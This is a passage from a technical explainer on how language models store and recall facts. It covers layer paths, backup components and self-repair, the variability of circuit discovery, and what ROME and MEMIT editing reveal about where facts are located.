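The researchers first located the point where the model no longer needs to process the name. Their lock operation copies the name's state after a chosen layer into every later layer, so those layers cannot change it, but attention heads at the final word can still read it. Working upwards from the embeddings, the researchers found that layer 9 was the earliest layer at which they could lock the state in the Merkel example and still get "German".

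The model may not need every layer up to that point. To find out which ones it can skip, the researchers used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which the model completes with "English". The two names must be of the same kind and have the same number of tokens. The isolate operation then runs the Merkel prompt with some changes at the name. To isolate layers 4 and 8, for example:

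1. Layer 4 receives the original embeddings of "Angela Merkel" instead of the output of the layer below.
2. Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
3. The skipped layers receive the states they had at "Bill Gates".

Attention heads that read the name in a skipped layer therefore get information about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need those layers to process Merkel's name.

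The researchers chose the layers with a greedy search, which makes the longest possible jump at each step. When they fed Merkel's embeddings directly into layer 5, the model answered "English". Layer 4 was the highest layer that still gave "German", so it became the first step. The longest jump that worked from there was to layer 8. The search ends when locking the output of the latest step gives the right answer, or when it reaches the limit, here layer 9.

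Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal attribute path. "Minimal" means that every layer in the path is necessary, but a shorter path may still exist. A shorter first jump might allow longer jumps later, and a greedy search would miss this.

They then repeated the search with the model's last layer as the limit to look for an alternative path. This let the search make longer jumps and end at a later layer.

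### How many layers a fact needs

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they used 2,000 facts from CounterFact that it recalled correctly, all with one-token answers. The table shows the averages for the original (primary) paths and the alternative ones.

| | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
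| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Processing at the name could usually stop within the first quarter of the model's layers, although some facts needed layers as late as 15 or 20. Most paths contained several layers, which is evidence against the idea that a single layer retrieves a fact.

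The claim that retrieval is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of primary paths skip at least one layer, compared with only 33.1% in Llama. Llama's paths end at layer 4.61 on average. If the first layer is layer 0, they could use an average of 5.61 layers, and they use 4.91, or 88%. Qwen's paths use 78%, so even they include most of the layers up to their end point.

The skips do not seem to be a side effect of inserting information about another person. When the researchers gave the skipped layers an earlier state of Merkel's own name instead of Gates's, the primary paths had almost the same average length, 5.88 steps in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen.

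Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store a fact across several layers, and suggest this may help explain why the best layers to edit are often not those where localisation places the fact. But a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. It might combine "Angela" with "Merkel", as the early layers in the athletes study combined first names and surnames, or convert the state into a form the next layer can use. The researchers list such conversions among the possible roles of a path layer, but their method can't distinguish them from storage.

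They also checked whether the paths contain a step at which the model explicitly identifies the person. They inserted states from each path into a prompt made up of names and descriptions, to see if the model would write out the full name. For names of more than one token, this worked for only 12.9% of Llama's primary paths and 9.1% of Qwen's. The result gives little support to the idea that recall must pass through a recognisable "this is Angela Merkel" state, but doesn't rule it out, since later layers could use a state that identifies Merkel even if the model can't write out her name from it.

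### What the final state leaves out

The lock operation shows when the model can stop processing the name, but it leaves the earlier states in place, and attention heads may already have read them. To test whether the final state of the name is enough by itself, the researchers inserted it into all later layers and gave the earlier layers the states from the Gates prompt. Llama then failed to produce the right answer for 44.5% of its primary paths, and Qwen failed for 56.1%.

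Conflicting information about Gates can't explain all of these failures. When the researchers put Merkel's final state into every layer, so that nothing from the Gates prompt remained, Llama still failed in 37.0% of cases. Early layers don't normally receive such a state, which may have caused some of the errors. But the final state is clearly necessary, because replacing it and all later states of the name with Gates's made the model fail in more than 99% of cases.

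In a further test, Hochman and colleagues changed a path layer's input at the name but restored its output there. If the model then answers wrongly, the answer depended on other tokens reading Merkel's information in that layer. Half of Llama's primary paths and 64% of Qwen's had at least one such layer. About 15% of all paths needed the correct information even in layer 0, where the name's state is still just its embeddings. This result, which the researchers did not expect, suggests that part of the recall sometimes happens at later tokens, so a path through the layers at the name is only part of the route to the answer.

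### Alternative and hybrid paths

The second search found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. On average, these paths ended about ten layers later than the primary ones and used more layers. The researchers also joined early steps of a primary path to later steps of the alternative path for the same fact. In an invented example, if the primary path used layers 4 and 8 and the alternative used layers 6, 11 and 15, one hybrid would use layers 4, 11 and 15. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. In those cases, some later layers could continue from a state that neither original path would have given them.

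The alternative paths are deeper partly because the search always makes the longest jump it can. Their depth also depends on the states given to the skipped layers. When those states contained no information about Gates, the average end of an alternative path moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73 in Llama and from 18.06 to 20.87 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that conflicting information forces the model to compute the answer earlier. The location of the second path is therefore less certain than its existence.

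It is also unclear whether a model ever uses these paths in normal operation, since the experiment feeds a name's embeddings directly into a middle layer, which never happens in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the deeper layers may play no such role in ordinary runs and may be leftovers from training. But they tried only two search limits, so there may be many more paths than they found.

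A less artificial test would remove what one necessary early layer adds at the name and let all the other layers run normally. If the model still answered "German", and later layers contributed more than before, the alternative path would be a working backup.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Researchers have found backups of this kind at the last position of a prompt. In the name-completion circuit, for example, Wang and colleagues identified eight heads that take over from others. Four already behaved much like the heads they replace, but others did not, including one that normally copied the wrong name. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains it to work when parts are missing.

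McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top word. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

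In most layers, ablation lowered the top word's logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top word's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Judged by ablation, a layer that directly added 5 points would therefore seem to add only about 1.5.

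To see how this affects the evidence from ablation, suppose the toy model from the first section has an extra neuron K, which adds 5 to the logit of "Ottawa" on the Canada prompt only when neuron N is inactive.

| Ablated | Logit of "Ottawa" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 |
| N | 9 | 1 |
| K | 10 | 0 |
| N and K | 4 | 6 |

In the intact model, N supplies 6 of the 10 points, but removing it lowers the total by only 1. The model uses N to produce the answer but can still produce it without N. Removing K alone has no effect, so K looks like a neuron that has nothing to do with Canada. K's ability to contribute to the answer shows only when both N and K are removed.

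Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this problem to a puzzle about causation that philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. If we looked only at what happens without Suzy's throw, we would conclude that she didn't cause the bottle to break. Mueller classes backup heads as an example of preemption. The alternative layer paths are a weaker case, because they show only that another path can produce the answer, not that it would have done so if the first had failed.

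If both rocks hit at once, the outcome is overdetermined, and removing either throw alone doesn't change it. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of one output usually add up, so that removing any one of them has a measurable effect. The proposed degenerate sets of neurons for a fact, each enough to produce the answer, would be an example if they are all active together.

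### How much repair comes from backups

A small effect from ablation doesn't prove that the model has a dedicated backup. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. Later parts of the model often compensated, but only partly, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, the model did better without the head.

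They estimate that perhaps 30% of this self-repair comes from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which increases the contributions of all the remaining components without any of them having to take over the missing head's function.

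Some of the repair also comes from components that suppress the answer less than usual. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to small sets of MLP neurons, which varied by prompt. These neurons normally cancel some of what earlier components add, and cancel less of it after an ablation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mechanism in the attention heads of the name-completion circuit. When the main copying heads are missing, the backup heads attend more to the correct name, while heads that suppress the names they attend to give it less attention.

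In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to search for the components that take over. They measure the effect of ablating each head in the intact model and again after removing a known part of the circuit, then rank the heads by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, K's effect would grow from 0 to 5 once N is removed. They prove that scoring each component separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

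They tested the method on the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small. Removing its three main copying heads lowered the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backup heads at their usual outputs, the gap fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that these heads account for much of the compensation. The new ranking identified the eight heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model.

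The method requires researchers to already know the main components, and it is less accurate on other prompts and other groups of heads. Its ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve such tests, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12. Gong and colleagues also tested attention heads, not MLP neurons, and none of their tasks involved recalling a fact.

### Whether a fact has one circuit

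If a model has two routes to "German", a circuit with only one of them can have a perfect faithfulness score, which is why Wang and colleagues added their stricter completeness test. A small circuit may therefore describe one route correctly but leave out others that produce the same answer.

The usual search methods tend to miss the second route. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe connections as an OR gate when any one of them is enough to activate the next component. As the ACDC example showed, a search based on ablation keeps at most part of such a gate. Patching a normal value into a run on a different prompt can reveal each connection, because each is enough by itself. But patching alone misses components that only work together, so the researchers combine the two methods. In GPT-2 small, the connections in an OR gate almost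 always came from heads with the same function, as we would expect of backups.

Even the combined method measures one change at a time, and the result depends on what the rest of the model is doing. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard patching score mixes a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In the name-completion circuit, this mixing hides some components and exaggerates others. Researchers explaining how a model uses a fact should therefore specify whether their account describes only the intact model or also predicts which components take over after damage. If it describes only the intact model, it is not refuted when the answer survives the removal of a circuit.

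A model may also use different components for the same fact when the question's format changes. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) asked for facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, they trained a program to select a small set of neurons and attention heads. With facts about official languages in OLMo-2-7B, ablating a set lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

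These sets are not interchangeable. If they were, the others could have taken over and accuracy would have fallen much less. The model depended less on a format's set when it reasoned in writing before answering. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, ablating a format's set lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Written reasoning seems to let the model access the fact through components it uses for other formats.

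The experiment doesn't show that each format has an entirely separate circuit. The training penalised any set of components that affected other formats, which made the search less likely to select shared components, such as neurons that respond to France in every question about it. The formats could therefore share the early part of the computation and differ only later. Testing this would require a search that allows shared components and then checks which ones are needed for each format.

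## Whether circuit discovery recovers one mechanism: 75 circuits for one copying task

When a search returns different components for two versions of a question, the model may be working differently, or the search may have returned different parts that do the same job. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They chose a task that needs no stored knowledge, so they could change the words in a prompt without changing what the model has to do.

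The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Given "A B C D … A B C", the model should answer "D". Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, then the first five words again. The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text, and used a mixture of all four as a control. Rare words were only slightly harder for most of the models. The four larger models answered correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every band.

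For each of these five conditions, they drew three separate sets of prompts. They ran ACDC, the search that removes edges one at a time, with every set on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

### Different edges that do the same job

To compare two circuits, the researchers divided the number of edges they share by the number of edges found in either:

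Overlap = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one)

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.366, and circuits found with new samples of prompts from the same band had an overlap of 0.385. Across the five models, the two overlaps differed by 0.013 to 0.032. Changing the frequency band therefore changed which edges the search kept only slightly more than drawing new prompts did. This makes the low overlap between bands weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

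The circuits showed other signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more edges than circuits for common words. They also transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare ones.

A more direct test is whether the edges found in only one band help that band in particular. The researchers began with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, the universal core, and added the edges specific to one band. They then calculated

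Transfer efficiency = (average gain in accuracy on the other conditions) / (gain on the band's own prompts)

In Pythia-1.4B, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, a ratio of 0.97. If the edges helped only on their own band, the ratio would be close to 0. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. The ratio was at least 0.93 in the other models above 70 million parameters and 0.81 in the smallest model.

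A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained for the edges' own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to their replacement values, because it disappeared when they used zeros, but weak specialisation is still possible. With zeros, the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point in the three largest models, which left almost nothing to compare. With average values, the advantage in those models was larger, at 4.8 to 6.9 points, although not statistically significant.

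The universal core alone kept 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found in three or four of the five conditions produced a core that recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Redundancy would explain this. Suppose either of two edges is enough, and three of the five searches keep the first edge while the other two keep the second. The universal core then contains neither edge, but the larger core contains the first.

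Two circuits that can replace each other may still work by different steps. The best evidence for shared steps is that the universal core contains the heads known to copy repeated sequences. One kind of head records which word came before each position, and another uses this record to find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the last word to the answer were in the core.

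The researchers also moved the state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the answer followed the moved state at least 94% of the time. This is weaker support because the figure comes from the layer where the swap worked best. In three of the five models, that was the last layer, where the state may already contain the answer.

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search samples from a family of interchangeable circuits. They leave open whether the model itself has several independent routes for copying. The alternative layer paths for "German" suggest that such routes exist for facts.

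### How the test changes the score

Whether a circuit seems complete also depends on how the researcher treats the edges outside it. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In source-level evaluation, all of a component's outgoing edges carry their normal values if the circuit includes at least one of them.

The toy model from the first section shows the difference. Suppose a search keeps the edges from head H to neuron N, from N to the output, and from neuron B to the output, but misses the edge from H to B. Edges outside the circuit carry their values from the prompt about France. At edge level, B receives no signal about Canada, so the logit of "Ottawa" is 8 instead of 10. At source level, H's signal reaches B through the missing edge because H is in the circuit, so the logit is 10 and the incomplete circuit gets a perfect score.

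In Pythia-1.4B, the universal core had an accuracy of 0.12 at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, even though it lacked necessary edges. That is an increase of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the smallest model. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already scored 0.88 at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The risk of overstating accuracy is greatest when researchers claim that a small shared core explains a task.

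The way a circuit is tested also affects its score. The 26-head circuit for completing sentences with a name recovered 87% of the model's performance in the original test. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the same circuit's median score rose well above 100%. Some combinations of settings gave scores below zero for certain prompts.

Individual sentences can have even more extreme scores, in the tens of thousands of percent. Wu and colleagues attribute such scores mainly to the denominator of the faithfulness formula. If the full model's effect on a sentence is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, faithfulness is 0.21/0.01, or 2,100%, although the two effects differ by only 0.2.

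The ablation partly defines the task, which creates a deeper ambiguity that averaging can't remove. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which counts how often the letter x has appeared. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. The correct circuit doesn't need this edge if the ablation replaces its value with one from another prompt, since that changes nothing, but does need it if the ablation sets the value to zero, since that destroys the positions.

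The same ambiguity affects circuits for facts. If the replacement values come from the prompt "The capital of France is", a circuit for "The capital of Canada is" can omit whatever recognises the word "capital". Yao and colleagues used zeros as replacement values, so their circuits had to include that part. Miller and colleagues also tested one factual circuit, from the athletes study. This circuit never gave the right sport when the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport, and did much better with average values. They point out that this doesn't refute the athletes study, which was meant to find where recall happens, not a complete circuit.

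Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, respond to this sensitivity with software that reports several checks instead of one faithfulness score. Researchers can then see where the checks disagree, but they still have to decide which ablation fits their question.

### When conditions do use different components

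Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether the method can detect a real difference, because the copying result would mean little if it could not. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. With one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of the last word and copy the word that followed it. With the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table of word pairs memorised in training.

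Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing attention heads impaired copying but not recall of the memorised table, and removing MLP layers did the opposite. After establishing this, the researchers searched for circuits using the same procedure as in the main experiment, and it detected the difference in all six models. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for repeated searches on one rule, and adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

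This control is especially relevant to facts because the memorised table is a simple form of factual recall. But the two rules used almost entirely different components, so the control doesn't show that the method would distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their parts, as two ways of recalling a capital might.

The sentence templates that Wu and colleagues studied look more like these two rules than like the frequency bands. As the first section described, their agreement circuits fell into two groups with almost no overlap. They also found that circuits depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M. They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in endless ways.

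| Comparison | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Do the circuits transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common words, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | Yes |
| Copying and a memorised table, small transformers | 0.789 | 0.211 | No |
| Groups of sentence templates, GPT-2 small | Substantial | Almost zero | One reported failure |

Both results can be true because the two teams changed different things. One team changed the frequency of the words, which leaves the copying rule and the layout of the prompt the same. The other changed the template, which can change what the model has to do. For instance, a new template may put another noun between the subject and the verb, and the model then has to ignore that noun.

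Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested subject-verb agreement, but with a fixed template and nouns from different frequency bands. Edges specific to one band again helped the other bands almost as much as their own, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. So even on agreement, changing only the words did not produce circuits with different functions.

A new template doesn't always require a new mechanism either. When the researchers removed the ten distracting words from the copying prompts, the new circuits in Pythia-160M had an overlap of only 0.539 with the old ones, but transfer was 96.7%. Low overlap alone therefore can't show that the model uses different mechanisms for two templates.

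One could separate the two explanations by running a circuit found with one template on sentences from the other, at edge level, and comparing it with a circuit found on a fresh sample of those sentences. If the two circuits do equally well, the search has found interchangeable parts. If the transferred circuit fails, a further test is to remove the edges distinctive to each circuit, one circuit at a time, from the full model. If each removal harms performance only on the template used to find that circuit, the model depends on different components for the two templates.

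Wu and colleagues mostly measured overlap, but they also describe one case that concerns what a circuit does. When they took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and patched it in another, the model favoured singular verbs instead. This single case shows that a circuit's function may not carry over between sentences, but not how often this happens.

### Many valid explanations of one small network

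When one circuit passes every test, other circuits may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this by counting such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or it could use "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. The researchers found 85 circuits within the network that gave the right answer on every test input. For each circuit, they found an average of 535.8 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activity, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

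They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under intervention. They tried two algorithms and found perfect matches for both, in 159 places altogether. None of the networks they trained had only one labelled circuit, though a demonstration by counterexample doesn't prove that every network has many explanations.

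The counts probably exaggerate the problem for language models. Adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit can create another perfect circuit, so some of the 85 may hardly differ. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a neuron can be labelled in many ways. When the researchers trained a network on up to four logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell. A language model's neurons handle far more varied input, which should rule out many labels. But larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

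Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. Such an explanation may be enough for someone who wants to change a fact, but it doesn't show that the model recalls Ottawa by one particular series of steps.

### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a remedy for the instability of searches. Their method wraps around any existing search:

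1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains. Repeat this many times.
2. Include a component if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs.
3. Exclude it if the search leaves it out in more than a share τ of the runs.
4. Otherwise make no decision, which in practice also leaves the component out.

With 99.9% confidence, every decision to include or exclude a component then stays the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example, and

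r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For example, r is 5 when p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95. In GPT-2 small, the method shrank two circuits without losing their perfect accuracy. The circuit for choosing a later year went from 4% of the model's edges to 1%, and the circuit for completing sentences with a name went from 30% to 12.9%.

The guarantee covers small changes to a dataset, not whether the circuit is the only one that works or whether it will work on a template missing from the data. If the search picks each of two interchangeable edges half the time, neither passes the vote, and the certified circuit may lose a step that the model needs. The universal core in Pythia-1.4B failed for a similar reason. Lowering τ towards 0.5 would keep more of these edges, but at τ = 0.5 the formula gives r = 0, so a simple majority vote has no guarantee. Losing interchangeable edges did not reduce accuracy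 in the GPT-2 tests, but none of those tests involved recalling a fact.

### Two heads for facts about countries

Most of this evidence comes from copying and grammar tasks, so it bears on facts indirectly. An exception is *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. Two of them, naming a country's capital and naming a person's country, required stored facts.

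The method finds a circuit without needing a second, contrasting prompt. For each of 100 examples per task, the researchers wrote five paraphrases and averaged the gradients of the loss with respect to the model's weights. Averaging should mostly cancel out directions specific to one wording, and the directions that recur across examples should reflect the task. The researchers ranked heads and MLP weights by their contribution to these recurring directions. To test a set of components, they kept only the part of the residual stream along that set's directions and measured how much the correct answer's lead over a wrong answer increased.

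A set of two heads had a strong effect on both factual tasks and almost none on the other ten. Its effect was 67.6 standard deviations above that of random sets of the same size on the capitals task, and 119 above on the task about people's countries. This is evidence for localisation, since a small part of the model matters for these facts but not for grammar or pronouns.

What the heads do is less clear. Both tasks involve countries, so the heads may deal with countries and not with factual recall in general. Testing facts about companies or athletes would help distinguish these possibilities. The heads also can't be the whole circuit. A set of nine components that contributed to all twelve tasks increased the correct answer's lead by 1.47 for capitals and 1.25 for people's countries, compared with 0.59 and 0.82 for the study's country set, although the results list that set as having one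 component instead of two.

The method's labels can be misleading. It classed another head, L8H11, as specific to capitals, but that head had about the same effect on a test of gender bias, 0.42 compared with 0.40. The method also averages over paraphrases before ranking anything, so it can't show whether each wording uses the same heads.

### An experiment on facts

Researchers could apply the copying study's design to facts. They would start with several hundred facts that a model gets right in at least three wordings, drawn from a few relations such as capitals, company owners and athletes' sports. For each relation and wording, they would run the circuit search on several separate samples of facts to see how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same.

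They would then test every circuit at edge level on facts left out of the search, using both the prompt wording it was found with and the other wordings. The tests should compare "Ottawa" with other capitals, so that a circuit can't succeed just by making capital cities more likely. Half the tests should take their replacement values from a prompt about another country, and half from a prompt about another property of Canada, such as its currency. Together, these would cover both recognising the subject and reading the relation.

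The graph should also have separate nodes for individual neurons and word positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues treated each MLP layer as one node and each edge as the same at every position. In such a graph, two wordings that use different neurons in the same layer look identical.

If circuits carry over between wordings as well as they do between samples of facts, then knowledge neurons differ so much across paraphrases mostly because the method selects different neurons from an interchangeable set. If circuits don't carry over, and removing the distinctive parts of each one harms only its own wording, the model has different mechanisms for the same fact. A mixed result seems more likely. Circuits might share the neurons that respond to "Canada" and the heads that extract "Ottawa", but differ in how they process the request for a capital. Swapping one stage at a time between circuits would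 show which stages differ.

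## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome: what editing shows about where a fact is

If researchers think they have found where a model stores a fact, they can try to change the fact there. Model editing alters some of a model's weights so that, for example, it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". Meng and colleagues used an editing method called ROME to test their causal tracing results. They concluded, roughly, that the altered weights held the fact if the edit worked and the model's answers about other landmarks didn't change, but later work gives good reasons to doubt this.

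### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes the output matrix W of a single MLP layer. The columns of W are the output vectors of the layer's neurons, so the layer's output is Wk, where k lists the activity of every neuron. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. This key is a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons, not the pattern that one neuron detects.

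To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Put 50 short random texts before "Eiffel Tower", record the neurons' activity at the last token of the name each time, and take the average, k*.
2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to find a vector v* that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
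3. Change W so that k* produces v* while other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that records which neurons tend to be active together. The added part is one column multiplied by one row, which is what "rank-one" means. For any key k, the layer's output changes by

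(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For k*, the fraction is 1, so the output becomes exactly v*. If another landmark's key gives a fraction of 0.1, that landmark gets a tenth of the change. C⁻¹ gives less weight to activity that is common in ordinary text, which keeps the fraction small for most other subjects.

ROME's update adds some multiple of the same vector, Λ, to the output vector of every neuron in the layer. Dai and colleagues had rewritten only the few neurons they had identified for each fact, which worked much less well. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new object was more probable than the true one for 100% of the CounterFact prompts and 96.4% of their paraphrases. With the knowledge-neuron method, the new object was more probable for only 28.7% of the prompts, up from 22.2% before any edit. ROME also had little effect on predictions about similar subjects. The true object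 was still more probable in 75.4% of prompts about them, compared with 78.1% before.

Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the peak in causal tracing at layer 15. They took this to confirm that the MLP layers there store the facts. But they conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at layer 18 shows that the layer can hold a fact about the Eiffel Tower, but doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

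Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their version, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the state that the subject's last token should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. To store many facts at once, MEMIT puts their keys into the columns of a matrix K and the missing parts of their values into a matrix R, and adds

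Δ = R Kᵀ (C₀ + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

to each layer's weights, where C₀ is a scaled version of C that protects existing associations. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them. Making the same edits one after another with ROME achieved 21.0%.

### Editing layers where tracing finds little

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing and editing also point to the same layers for individual facts. If they do, and tracing places one fact in layer 5 and another in layer 17, each fact should be easier to edit in the layer where tracing places it.

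They used 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers, restoring five neighbouring MLP outputs at a time, and then edited the fact with ROME at each of those layers. If p is the probability of the false answer, they scored an edit by

Rewrite score = [p(after) − p(before)] / [1 − p(before)]

An edit that raises p from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

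The tracing effect and the rewrite score were barely correlated. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20, but the usual edits still worked on them.

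The 94.7% should be read with caution because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the last layer's failure, which left little for tracing to explain. But the ceiling on ROME's scores can't be the only reason tracing explained so little, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers and with measures of paraphrases and similar subjects. Across their experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

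They also tried to make editing more like tracing. Erasing a true fact should depend on where it is, even if injecting a false one might not. Yet tracing was no better at predicting which layer was best for erasing a fact, or for making the model more confident of it. It helped in only one variant, in which they added noise to the subject, as causal tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

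Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows which states carry information during a run, which is a different question from where to edit. They do not conclude that the method is wrong. They also suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In their summary, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

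An edit can succeed at any stage that the answer depends on. In the toy model from the first section, changing neuron N could replace "Ottawa" with another city, but so could changing head H so that it stops recognising Canada. H and N have different functions, but editing either can change the answer, so a successful edit can't show which of them holds the fact. Similarly, an MLP layer that writes to the last token of "Eiffel Tower" can supply "Rome" as long as later attention heads read that token, whatever the layer normally does there.

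An edit can even succeed in a layer that the model doesn't need for the answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how, first for patches. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons. The first is active for landmarks in Rome, but its output vector is zero. The second would promote "Rome" but is inactive on every prompt. Their activity is (1, 0) for the Colosseum and (0, 0) for the Eiffel Tower. Replacing all of the tower's activity with the Colosseum's gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. But replacing only the part along the diagonal direction, (1, 1), gives (0.5, 0.5). The patch then promotes "Rome" through the second neuron, which the model never uses on its own.

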